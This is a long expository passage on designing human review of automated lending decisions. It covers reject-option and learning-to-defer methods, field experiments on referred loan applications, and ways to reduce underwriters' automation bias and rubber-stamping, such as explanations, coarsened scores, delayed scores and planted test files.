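Pattern recognition engineers faced a similar problem long before lenders automated their decisions. In papers published in 1957 and 1970, C. K. Chow studied systems that could withhold an answer when they were too likely to be wrong, which is known as the reject option. The name is confusing in lending because a system that "rejects" a case in this sense passes it on without deciding it.

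*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for a choice between two classes. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and withholding an answer carries a smaller fixed penalty, say 0.2. The system withholds its answer whenever the probability of either class is between 20 and 80 per cent. Outside that range, the chance of a mistake is below 20 per cent, so answering has a lower expected penalty than withholding.

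Chow also showed how the error rate falls as a system withholds more answers. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the improvement is greatest at first and then diminishes. The system first withholds answers on the cases where it would be wrong almost half the time. As the range widens, it withholds answers on more and more cases that it would have answered correctly.

In lending, wrongly refusing an applicant and wrongly approving one have different costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives the rule for this situation, which is to withhold an answer when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the fixed cost of withholding. In the credit example, refusing a good borrower forfeits €300 and approving a bad one loses €2,700. If the only cost of referral were €20, the lender should refer everyone with a default probability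 between 0.7 and 93.3 per cent. The referral rule gives the same range for a reviewer who never makes a mistake.

Real reviewers make mistakes, and the average cost of those mistakes varies too much between applications for the lender to add a single figure to the fixed amount. At the cut-off, the example reviewer's time and mistakes cost €236 per application on average. Using that amount everywhere gives a band from 8.7 to 21.3 per cent, and the upper limit is far too high. At 15 per cent, the lender would lose €44 on each referral compared with refusing automatically, because the reviewer still misses half of the bad borrowers and there are more of them than at the cut-off.

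Chow's rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and co-authors, who found that the rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors. They proposed setting separate thresholds for each class instead.

Credit scores are prone to such errors because the relationship between score and default changes over time. In Fair4All Finance's example from the first section, the default rate for scores of 668–722 rose from 7.4 to 10.1 per cent in a couple of years. With the costs assumed here, those applicants would have moved from just outside the referral band to the point where review is most valuable. A lender that had fixed its band in score points would have kept approving them automatically.

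### Learning to defer

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argued that a system should consider the reviewer's weaknesses as well as its own. In the paper's example, a model is poor at detecting an unusual form of melanoma. If the doctor who would take over is even worse at it, the model should make the prediction despite its uncertainty. In lending, a model's uncertainty about self-employed applicants does not justify referring them to an underwriter who struggles to read business accounts.

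Their method, called learning to defer, trains a model to choose which cases to hand over. For each past case it needs the correct answer, the model's prediction and the reviewer's decision. Let *s* be 1 if the system refers the case and 0 if it does not. Training then looks for the predictions and referrals that make the following total, added up over all cases, as small as possible:

(1 − *s*) × (model's loss) + *s* × (reviewer's loss + cost of referral).

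If the reviewer's loss is the same on every case, this reduces to the reject option. Otherwise, the system learns to refer cases where the reviewer is likely to outperform it by enough to justify the referral.

Madras and colleagues described two versions. The simpler one learns two thresholds on the model's output and refers every application that falls between them, as a lender's referral band does. The more flexible one also uses the details of the case, so it can refer only one of two applicants with the same probability of default. Only the second version could learn to send the graduate with payslips to an underwriter and decide the office worker's application automatically.

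In the experiments, models that could defer to a reviewer made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. The researchers had no suitable records of real decisions, so they simulated reviewers who were accurate, strongly biased or inconsistent. The results show that the method can adapt to known patterns of error, but a lender would still have to find out what errors its own underwriters make.

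#### Biased reviewers

If underwriters are biased against a group, a well-trained system should refer fewer of that group's members to them. This works only if the bias can be detected in the training data. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2019) studied a high-cost lender in the United Kingdom that assigned applicants to examiners almost at random. They compared profits on applicants who were on the borderline between approval and refusal, where unequal standards show up.

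Dobbie and colleagues found significant bias against immigrants and older applicants when they used the lender's preferred measure of long-run profit, but found none when they used the short-run measure that the lender used to evaluate its examiners. A referral system trained on the short-run measure would have missed this bias and could have kept sending the examiners the applicants they were judging too harshly.

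Referring an application to a person can also reveal something about the applicant. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that patterns of deferral in a loan system could leak demographic information. For example, if a lender refers most people with short domestic credit histories, and many of them are recent immigrants, anyone who sees the list of referrals can reasonably guess who has immigrated.

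#### Missing decisions

Most methods for learning to defer need a reviewer's decision on every training case. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a company which already refers only its difficult cases has no human decisions on the cases it handled automatically, and those cases differ from the ones it referred. So it cannot simply train a better referral system on the records of the old one.

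Lenders also face the selective labels problem. Even when they have an underwriter's refusal on file, they may have no way to tell whether it was right.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs less data than earlier methods for teams of reviewers. It needs only one reviewer's decision per case, rather than a decision from every reviewer, but it still needs the correct answer for every case. The method trains one model to estimate the correct answer and another to estimate how likely each reviewer is to be right.

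#### Limited reviewers

Alves and colleagues also accounted for reviewers' limited time. If one reviewer is better than the model and all the other reviewers, a method that ignores capacity will send that person every case. Their system instead assigns a whole batch at once and gives no reviewer more cases than they can take.

Assigning applications one by one can waste the best reviewer's time. Suppose Anna and Ben can each review one more application. On an ordinary application, Anna is right 90 per cent of the time and Ben 85 per cent. On a complicated one, Anna is right 85 per cent of the time and Ben only 50 per cent. If the ordinary application arrives first and goes to Anna because she is slightly better at it, Ben gets the complicated one, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.4. Swapping the two applications raises this to 1.7.

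In tests on financial fraud alerts with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 per cent. Alves and colleagues also advised against training the model to specialise in the cases it will keep, because this makes it worse at the cases it would hand over. It may have to decide those cases itself when staff are away.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) treats a reviewer's accuracy as varying with the amount of work already done, and sets lower and upper limits on workload. This approach could matter at a lender like the one Chen and colleagues studied, where officers did worse in the last working hour on Friday.

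*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a language model that refers cases to experts, where the drawback of a referral depends on how many cases are already waiting. A band that works when few cases are waiting may be too wide when underwriters have a backlog. The paper's system also learns as it runs, but it gets human feedback only on the cases it refers, and only after a delay. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) similarly combines long-run limits on each person's workload with learning who is good at which cases. Such learning would be slow in lending, since a default may take a year to appear.

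### A second look for refused applicants

*Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2008) tested what happens when a lender reconsiders people it has just refused. The lender was a South African company that made small, expensive loans to working people on low incomes. Its standard first loan ran for four months at an annual rate of 200 per cent, and the median loan in the experiment was $127, or about 40 per cent of the borrower's gross monthly income. A scoring model screened out the worst applications and made recommendations on the rest, which branch staff then decided. Senior managers believed branch staff were too strict.

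The experiment covered about 3,000 new applicants at eight branches between September and November 2004. Staff approved 1,405 of them in the normal way, then had to divide the refusals into two groups. The 705 applicants they judged clearly unacceptable, for reasons such as suspected fraud or excessive debt, stayed refused. The other 787 were marginal and entered the experiment.

For each marginal applicant, a computer program then randomly displayed a message either to approve the application or to leave it refused. The chance of an approval message was 50 per cent for applicants with better credit scores and 25 per cent for those with worse ones. In total, 325 people received an approval message on the program's display. The applicants did not know about any of this.

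Management told staff to follow the computer's message in every case. But the experiment did not change their pay, so they still had a reason to avoid risky loans, and the branch manager made the final decision. Managers approved only 172 (53 per cent) of the 325 applicants the computer had approved. They also lent to 7 of the 462 people whose refusals the computer had left in place.

By May 2005, 71.5 per cent of the second-look borrowers had repaid in full, compared with 76.4 per cent of those approved in the normal way. Karlan and Zinman estimated that the second-look loans still made a profit of 201 rand ($32) each after allowing for staff time, compared with 284 rand for ordinary first loans. The difference in profit could be due to chance.

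A lender could profit even when more than a quarter of borrowers failed to repay in full, because a standard loan of 1,000 rand brought in 470 rand of interest if the borrower kept to the schedule. Even if defaulters had repaid nothing, the lender would have broken even at a default rate of about 32 per cent, before staff costs. The cut-off in this market was far higher than the 10 per cent in the euro example.

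The profit per approved loan overstates the value of a second look, because staff also spent time on the 153 applicants they refused again. The estimated profit is about 107 rand per applicant across all 325. If each repeated refusal took half an hour of staff time, valued at the wage Karlan and Zinman used for processing approved loans, the profit falls to about 89 rand per applicant, so the second look was still worthwhile.

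The lender's original screening seems to have worked worst among applicants with low scores. In this group, second-look loans earned 197 rand each and ordinary loans 147 rand. Among applicants with high scores, ordinary loans earned more, 321 rand compared with 206 rand. The low-score result is based on only 85 second-look loans and could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that staff had picked out the best low-scoring applicants the first time.

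Karlan and Zinman also surveyed households six to twelve months later, reaching 626 of the 787. They compared everyone the computer had selected for approval with everyone whose refusal it had left in place, whether or not they got a loan. The selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. The selected applicants also reported somewhat more stress. Only about half of them received a loan because of the message, so the effects on those who did were probably about twice as large. One and two years after the experiment, the selected applicants' credit scores were no worse than the others'.

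The benefits may not carry over to other borrowers. *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a later experiment with small business owners in Manila that used a credit score to assign loans at random to marginal applicants. The results did not support the usual claim that such loans increase business profits and household consumption.

The main limitation of the South African experiment as a guide to designing referral is that it did not test the managers' judgment. They may have picked the 172 best applicants, or they may have chosen no better than chance while the lender profited simply from relaxing its standards. If the 153 people they refused again would have repaid just as well, the lender could have earned more by approving all 325 automatically. Nobody knows whether those 153 would have repaid, because they never got a loan. The experiment is good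 evidence that the lender was refusing too many people, but much weaker evidence that it needed a person to choose which of them to approve.

### Referring refusals only, or both sides of the cut-off

A lender can limit human review to applications that the model would refuse, as in South Africa, or also send reviewers some that it would approve. The table compares these options for the example reviewer, who approves 70 per cent of good borrowers and refuses 50 per cent of bad ones. Each row describes 1,000 applications.

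| Applications | Good borrowers who get a loan | Defaulters who get a loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% default probability, approved automatically | 910 | 90 | €30,000 |
| 9% default probability, referred | 637 | 45 | €49,600 |
| 11% default probability, refused automatically | 0 | 0 | €0 |
| 11% default probability, referred | 623 | 55 | €18,400 |

The lender gains about as much from reviewing refusals as from reviewing approvals, so reviewing only refusals would give up roughly half the benefit. But reviewing refusals gives loans to 623 applicants who will repay, while reviewing approvals prevents 45 defaults by denying loans to 273 applicants who would have repaid. A lender concerned mainly with wrongful refusals therefore has good reason to review only refusals.

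But some approvals need review for the applicant's sake. A default harms the borrower too, and a model built to predict repayment may not flag someone who would repay only by going without necessities. The credit union in Fair4All Finance's guide refers applicants close to their credit limits to a person for a similar reason.

If a lender refers applications on both sides of the cut-off, an underwriter should need a strong reason to refuse someone the model would approve, and a strong reason to approve someone it would refuse. Suppose a lenient reviewer approves 95 per cent of good borrowers but catches only 25 per cent of bad ones, while a strict reviewer approves 45 per cent of good borrowers and catches 75 per cent of bad ones. At the cut-off, both are worth exactly as much as the reviewer in the example. Away from it, the lenient reviewer is better suited to applications the model would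 approve, and the strict reviewer to those it would refuse. The lenient reviewer's band runs from 5.1 to 11.5 per cent and the strict reviewer's from 8.4 to 14.2 per cent.

The choice also affects what the lender can learn, because reviewing refusals adds repayment records and reviewing approvals removes them.

The lender can avoid that loss, and measure *a* and *b* directly, by testing underwriters on some applications just below the cut-off. The underwriters record a decision on each application, and the lender then grants the loan whatever they decided, provided that the applicant can afford it. The underwriters should not know which applications are in the test. These loans are profitable on average, so the only extra expense compared with automatic approval is the underwriters' time.

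1,000 such reviews would cost €20,000. At a default probability of 9 per cent, about 90 of the borrowers would default, which is enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, the share of bad borrowers that underwriters catch. A difference of a few points can determine whether there is any band of applications worth referring, so a lender with small loan volumes may never be sure that its referrals save more than they cost.

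Wherever the lender sets the borderline range, applications outside it still get an automatic decision, so having underwriters review those inside it does not by itself settle the legal status of the rest.

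## Why reviewers confirm the model, and which designs reduce it

A lender that pays for a review gets nothing from it if the reviewer always follows the model's score. But reviewers may agree with the model for good or bad reasons, and the remedy depends on why they agree.

Suppose an applicant's credit report includes a court judgment against someone else with the same name. The model estimates a 20 per cent probability of default and recommends refusal. One underwriter notices that the date of birth on the judgment doesn't match, but refuses anyway because the model is usually right. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants. A colleague with the same file clicks "confirm" without opening the report. This is rubber-stamping, in which the reviewer confirms the output without assessing the case. The colleague may not trust the model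 at all, and may confirm its output only because there are another 60 files to finish that day.

Suppose the judgment really is against the applicant. An underwriter who checks it and agrees to the refusal is right to follow the model. One who approves the loan because the applicant sounded honest on the phone may be making the opposite error by ignoring good advice. Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for a general reluctance to follow algorithms, even accurate ones.

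The decision alone often doesn't show whether a reviewer checked the case carefully or rubber-stamped the model's refusal, because a careful reviewer who agrees with the model also refuses the application.

### What an agreement rate can show

The rate at which reviewers agree with the model is the easiest thing for a lender to measure. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them wrong. The table compares five reviewers.

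| Reviewer | Agreement | Wrong recommendations corrected | Correct recommendations overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Makes 20 overrides, all justified | 98% | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Makes 20 overrides at random | 98% | about 1 | about 19 | about 58 |
| Makes 20 overrides, all mistaken | 98% | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Makes 200 overrides and finds every error | 80% | 40 | 160 | 160 |

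Three of these reviewers agree with the model 98 per cent of the time, but one halves the number of errors and another increases it by half. The model alone makes 40 errors. If a reviewer makes *o* overrides and *c* of them correct a mistake, 40 + *o* − 2*c* errors remain. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if more than half of them are right. That is difficult when the model is right 96 per cent of the time, because the reviewer has to find the few cases where the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

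Error counts can also mislead, because some errors cost the lender more than others. Suppose a lender gains €300 on a repaid loan and loses €2,700 on a defaulted one, and a reviewer refuses 20 applicants whom the model would approve. Three would have defaulted and 17 would have repaid. The number of errors rises from 40 to 54, but the lender is €3,000 better off, while the 17 applicants who would have repaid are worse off.

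Lenders need to measure at least how often reviewers override the model's wrong recommendations and how often they override its correct ones. Both rates are hard to measure because nobody observes whether refused applicants would have repaid. Some errors are also impossible to spot in advance. If 100 applicants each have a 5 per cent probability of default, about five will default, and a reviewer with no further information cannot tell which ones.

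A high agreement rate can be a warning sign. If a reviewer has confirmed thousands of recommendations in a row, spending a few seconds on each, the lender should find out why.

### Why confirming is the easier choice

Checking is tedious when a model is usually right, so a more accurate model can leave more errors uncorrected. Suppose a model gets 10 of every 100 recommendations wrong, and an attentive reviewer catches seven of those errors, leaving three. The lender then switches to a model that gets only four wrong. The reviewer now sees one error in every 25 files instead of one in every ten, and eventually stops looking. All four errors remain, one more than with the worse model.

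In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of how recruiters use AI to review CVs, Dell'Acqua developed a formal model of this problem. As the AI improves, people have less reason to try, so a very good algorithm may produce worse joint decisions than a mediocre one. This need not happen. If the credit reviewer had kept catching 70 per cent of errors with the better model, only about one in 100 decisions would have been wrong.

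Reviewers also have to think about blame. An underwriter who overrides a refusal is responsible for the loan, and a default will show up in the records. Confirming a mistaken refusal is safe, because the applicant never gets a loan and so can't show that they would have repaid it. If the underwriter follows a recommendation to approve and the borrower defaults, the underwriter can at least cite the model's recommendation. A cautious employee would therefore confirm most recommendations, particularly refusals, even without trusting the model very much.

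Pay can also lead reviewers to overrule the model. In Chen and colleagues' study, the employer rewarded officers for volume, and they often approved applicants whom the model would have refused, but disagreeing with the model did not make their reviews careful.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

Reviewers who ignore a model can cause as much trouble as those who always follow it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports a 2023 experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment tested for both problems among 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany. The 705 who worked in banking chose whom to lend to, and the 706 who worked in human resources chose whom to hire.

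The applicants were 528 members of the public, who had made real decisions for small sums of money. For the lending task, each was told that a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, would grow to 300 points and that they could return any amount of it. They returned 108 points on average. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. The screen showed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants repaid, and recruiters earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums.

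Gaudeul and colleagues randomly divided the professionals into three groups. Among the bankers, 225 decided alone, 239 had advice from a "fair" AI, and 241 had advice from a "generic" AI. Both systems graded each of an applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. The fair system ignored gender and nationality, while the generic system used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

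#### How participants used the advice

Participants mostly disregarded the grades. Even when one applicant was two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Because they rarely did, the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

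The warning about discrimination made little difference, since participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They did not follow either system very much, so two summaries from the Commission that appear to conflict are compatible. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) describes how much participants followed the advice, and reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) compares the two systems, and reports that participants were just as likely to follow either.

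Yet the advice changed who got chosen. Participants deciding alone favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led participants to discriminate against women and Italians. A small influence can have this effect if it always favours the same group. Suppose bankers deciding alone would choose the woman in 52 of 100 pairs of one woman and one man. If the AI changes five of those decisions in favour of the man, the bankers choose the woman in only 47 pairs.

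Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with either AI as without one. Before making any choices, participants had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred, and Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) were concerned that even an unbiased model might help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* gives the example of a decision-maker who chooses a woman over a man only if she seems at least two points better. If the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6, a decision-maker who learns this from an accurate model chooses the man. Without the model, the decision-maker might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and choose the woman. The experiment gave no sign that the fair AI had this effect.

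A lender that tested only the fair model would have found that it ignored gender and nationality, but would have missed the bias its staff added. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) also concludes from behavioural experiments that testing a model on its own is not enough, and researchers need to study how people use it.

#### How far the results apply to lending

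Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the task was unlike most credit reviews. Participants chose between two people with fairly similar grades, and could not phone them or ask for documents. A mistake cost participants a few euros. Unlike real borrowers, the applicants had no legal duty to repay and could keep everything.

The main results also combine bankers and recruiters, so they don't show whether bankers relied on the advice more or less than recruiters did. The finding that people took little notice of a warning about discrimination is probably more relevant to lenders than the 55 per cent figure, which could be very different for an underwriter with a long queue and a model they use every day.

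### What reviewers need in order to disagree

Gaudeul and colleagues later interviewed 13 of the participants, who were generally positive about AI but trusted it more to analyse data than to guide decisions. They trusted it least to judge soft qualities, such as how well someone had done in an interview. They believed they could judge individual circumstances better than AI could.

The thirteen volunteers also saw their role as representing their employer. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. The sample is small, but their comments suggest that telling reviewers to use their judgment will achieve little unless the lender changes the conditions they work in.

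An underwriter who has to complete 40 files in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. A half-hour telephone call takes as long as two and a half files. If the lender measures only the number of completed files, its most careful underwriters will appear to perform worst. Fatigue also makes careful review harder, as it did for the officers Chen and colleagues studied.

**Authority.** Reviewers need the power to change the outcome without too much trouble. In the slider experiment, suppliers departed from the recommendation more when doing so was made easier. If every override needs a manager's signature but confirmation doesn't, a busy reviewer will confirm the doubtful cases.

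**Targets.** A target for agreement encourages rubber-stamping, but a target for disagreement is no better. A reviewer who must override 20 of every 1,000 decisions, but cannot tell which are wrong, can meet the target by choosing at random. In the earlier example, this increases the number of errors from 40 to about 58.

Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. One explanation is that they hold whoever told them to use it responsible. Making reviewers personally responsible for every default could make them even more reluctant to reverse a refusal. A lender could instead judge them on whether they made reasonable use of the information they had.

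**Training.** Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, note that most research on training people to avoid errors of judgment finds the training ineffective unless it is very extensive, as in a statistics course. Even then, people rarely apply the lessons outside the field where they learned them. A general warning about automation bias is therefore unlikely to help much. Teaching underwriters which facts are missing from their model's inputs, and showing them examples of its past mistakes, might be more useful.

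**Information.** To find a mistaken court judgment, the reviewer needs the credit report, and probably a way to contact the applicant.

### Explaining the recommendation

Lenders can show reviewers which facts led to a recommendation. If the screen lists a court judgment as the main reason for refusal, the reviewer knows to check the judgment first.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, tested explanations in a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether the machine explained its recommendation. Evaluators did not improve on the machine when they had only a large amount of information or only explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone, and gaps between men and women narrowed.

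Lu and Zhang found that combining an explanation with a fuller file prompted evaluators to think again. The evaluators connected newly noticed facts with others they had overlooked, and sometimes corrected the machine's mistakes as a result. For example, an explanation might list three recent changes of address as a reason for refusal, while the fuller file shows that the applicant is a junior doctor who moves between hospitals.

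*The Power of Disagreement*, by Lu and his co-authors, reports a field experiment on loan applications. Evaluators had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, although the benefit varied across the four conditions.

In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an Arizona State University interview, Lu says the treatment in this study was showing loan officers the factors behind the AI's recommendation. The introduction to the interview describes the officers as doing better when encouraged to question the AI, but showing them those factors is different from prompting them to disagree.

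According to Lu, the algorithm was already highly accurate, so evaluators were usually right to follow it. The improvement came from the relatively few cases in which they corrected its mistakes. Showing them the rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it helped them choose when to disagree. Similarly, replacing the reviewer who makes 20 random overrides with the one who makes 20 justified ones would hardly change the agreement rate.

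The most useful signal was self-contradiction, Lu and his co-authors' term for cases where the factors highlighted by the algorithm seemed inconsistent with one another. For instance, an evaluator might become suspicious if the algorithm recommended refusal while citing a stable income and a long record of repayment. Other differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

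Lu also says that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. This is encouraging for applicants, since a reviewer could easily reduce refusals by approving people indiscriminately. The two papers are not fully independent evidence, because they share an author and have similar designs. They are still more relevant to everyday lending than the Joint Research Centre's experiment, because participants evaluated actual loan applications.

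#### When reviewers would rather not know

Explanations work only if people read them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. When the explanation showed that the AI penalised female or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation.

Participants whose bonuses depended on loan repayment asked for the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided the explanations less when these seemed purely financial or when the borrowers' demographics were hidden. Some participants apparently wanted to follow a profitable recommendation without learning that it was discriminatory.

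The experiment's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, describes a plan to recruit people through Prolific, where members of the public take part in research for pay. Professional underwriters may behave differently, especially if an auditor could later ask what they knew. But the result is a good reason to display explanations automatically instead of behind a button. A secondary experiment also supports this, because participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their own information and made their decisions more accurate.

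Explanations also take time to read, and they don't guarantee that people will use a model well. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how the AI had graded every characteristic, but still made little use of its advice. An underwriter with no other information may find a plausible explanation reassuring and stop checking. In lending, explanations probably help most when the underwriter has the documents needed to test them.

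### Showing less of the score

Another option is to show reviewers the model's estimate as one of a few broad categories instead of a precise score. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this coarsening. They tested it with 150 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Participants earned a $0.10 bonus each time they approved a loan that the borrower repaid or refused one that the borrower did not repay.

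Dreyfuss and Hoong randomly assigned participants to five groups. One group saw no AI score, one saw the full probability, and three learned only whether the score was above a threshold of 30, 50 or 70 per cent.

The theory predicted that a threshold of 50 per cent would work best. Both kinds of correct decision earned the same bonus, so a person relying only on the AI should approve when repayment is more likely than not. With the gain of €300 and loss of €2,700 used earlier, the threshold would be a 90 per cent probability of repayment.

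People can sometimes make better decisions with less information. If the AI gives an applicant a 55 per cent chance of repaying, a specialist who gives the AI too little weight might follow a slightly unfavourable first impression and refuse. If the screen shows only that the score is above 50 per cent, the same specialist can't tell this applicant from one with a score of 95 per cent. The specialist then approves, because a signal that covers many strong applicants is more persuasive.

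The results matched the prediction. Specialists who saw the 50 per cent threshold made correct decisions 4 percentage points more often than those who saw the full probability, and 6 points more often than those with no AI. They also decided about 7 per cent faster than those who saw the full probability. Dreyfuss and Hoong calculate that the 4-point gain closed 40 per cent of the gap to a perfectly rational decision-maker.

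Given a choice with money at stake, more than half of the specialists preferred a simpler threshold signal, or no AI at all, to the full probability. Those who chose the threshold signal were willing to give up more than a third of their bonus per case for it.

With AI assistance, men improved nearly four times as much as women because they were more willing to rely on the advice. Both had done about equally well without it. Less experienced specialists did worse alone but improved more with assistance. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that setting each person's threshold from their past decisions would give about 45 per cent of specialists a different threshold from the standard one and raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. This is a prediction from a statistical model, and a lender would need a record of each person's decisions to try this approach.

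#### The wrong remedy for automation bias

In this experiment, the specialists' own reading of an application added no useful information to the AI score, so they were likely to do worse whenever they departed from the best decision based on that score. Coarsening helped because it brought their decisions closer to the AI's. This is good evidence that coarsening makes reviewers less likely to ignore accurate advice, but not that it reduces rubber-stamping.

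Showing only the model's recommendation, without the score, could do harm when an underwriter has relevant knowledge. Suppose the cut-off is a 10 per cent probability of default, and the screen shows "refuse" for one applicant at 11 per cent and another at 40. Proof of a pay rise might justify lending to the first applicant but not the second. An underwriter who sees only "refuse" doesn't know how much new evidence each case needs. Adding a category for scores just beyond the cut-off would restore some of this information.

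A score that reviewers never see cannot influence them, but they also lose the information it provides. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, specialists working without AI were about 2 points less accurate than those who saw the full probability. This suggests that a lender should not permanently hide a good score from reviewers who have little other information.

Hiding the model's recommendation from underwriters can also be difficult. If they only receive applications with scores just below the cut-off, they can infer the recommendation from receiving the file at all. A label such as "refer to decline" also reveals it. To keep the recommendation hidden, the lender would have to mix in some applications that the model would approve, and pay for those extra reviews.

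### Judging before seeing the score

A less drastic approach is to delay showing the model's score. The underwriter reads the application and records a provisional decision with a short reason before seeing the score, and can change the decision afterward.

Withholding the model's score until the underwriter has read the file makes it harder to rubber-stamp, because there is nothing to confirm at first. It also keeps the score from influencing how the underwriter reads the file. For example, an underwriter who has already noticed the wrong date of birth on a court judgment has to decide whether the score is a reason to disregard that error.

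The lender can also use the record of provisional decisions to see how often underwriters defer to the model. If an underwriter's provisional decision agrees with the model in 70 per cent of cases and the final decision agrees in 99 per cent, the underwriter is giving way in almost every disagreement. That may be sensible if the model is much better, but the underwriter is deferring too much if the abandoned provisional decisions would often have been right.

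There is little evidence for this design in lending. Dreyfuss and Hoong compared specialists who saw different scores, but did not test whether the timing of the scores mattered. The design also carries a risk, because an underwriter who has written down a decision may defend it against good advice, which seemed to be the most common error in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

The main drawback of delaying the score is that reviews take longer, because the underwriter can't use it to decide which parts of the file to read closely. A lender could limit this by delaying the score only for a random sample of referrals, perhaps one in ten. The lender could then measure how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the score, although they might rubber-stamp the rest of the referrals.

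In a stricter design, the first reviewer decides without seeing the model's decision, and a second reviewer settles any disagreement. If the first reviewer and the model disagree on 150 of 1,000 applications, and each review costs €20, the second reviews add €3,000 to the €20,000 for the first. The second reviewer should not know which decision came from the model, or they may side with it.

### Requiring reasons

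Asking for a written reason makes the reviewer identify a fact that supports the decision, and lets somebody else check it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that lenders and other organisations monitor overrides for bias and allow people to justify them. In their experiment, this would have helped to expose participants who overrode the fair AI simply because they preferred applicants of their own nationality.

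A lender that requires reasons only for overrides makes it easier to confirm the model's decision than to disagree with it. If a reason takes five minutes to write, an underwriter with 12 minutes per file must spend nearly half that time writing one in order to disagree. Requiring a short reason for every decision removes this difference, but underwriters then have to write reasons for many routine cases. To reduce that work, a lender could require reasons, for confirmations and overrides alike, only when an application is near the cut-off or the file contains information the model did not use.

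The evidence for requiring longer comments is again indirect. In Chen and colleagues' study, officers who wrote long comments added more profit, but they may have written more because they had found out more. Requiring other officers to write longer comments would not necessarily give them anything useful to say. Reviewers can also paste a sentence such as "I agree with the risk assessment" into every file without assessing the risk.

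A better question is one that the reviewer can answer only by examining the case. In the case of the mistaken court judgment, the reviewer might have to name the document that confirms the applicant's identity. In the junior doctor's case, the reviewer might have to say whether the changes of address have an explanation. Such questions take time to design, and reviewers may start to look only for the facts they need to complete the form.

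### Planting test cases

Lenders can test whether reviewers are paying attention by placing files with planted errors among the real ones. One file might contain a court judgment with the wrong date of birth, and another might list an annual salary as if it were monthly. The model's recommendation follows from the faulty data, so an attentive reviewer should question it. Because the lender planted the error, it knows the right answer immediately and does not have to wait a year to see whether the borrower defaults.

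Some test files should contain correct recommendations, because otherwise a reviewer who overrode every recommendation would get a perfect score. For example, a lender could give three underwriters 30 files with faulty recommendations and 30 with sound ones over several months.

| Underwriter | Faulty recommendations overridden | Sound recommendations overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
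| Ben | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Clara | 25 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Anna finds most of the planted errors and leaves the sound recommendations alone. Ben confirms nearly everything. Clara finds slightly more errors than Anna but seems to distrust the model in general. Ben's workload may explain his result, so before blaming him, the lender should check how much time he had.

Test cases could also give reviewers a reason to keep looking. If real applications contain only a few detectable errors, adding test cases with planted errors lets careful reviewers find errors more often. In theory, this should counter the loss of attention in Dell'Acqua's model, but none of the lending experiments by Lu et al. or by Dreyfuss and Hoong measured the effect of test cases.

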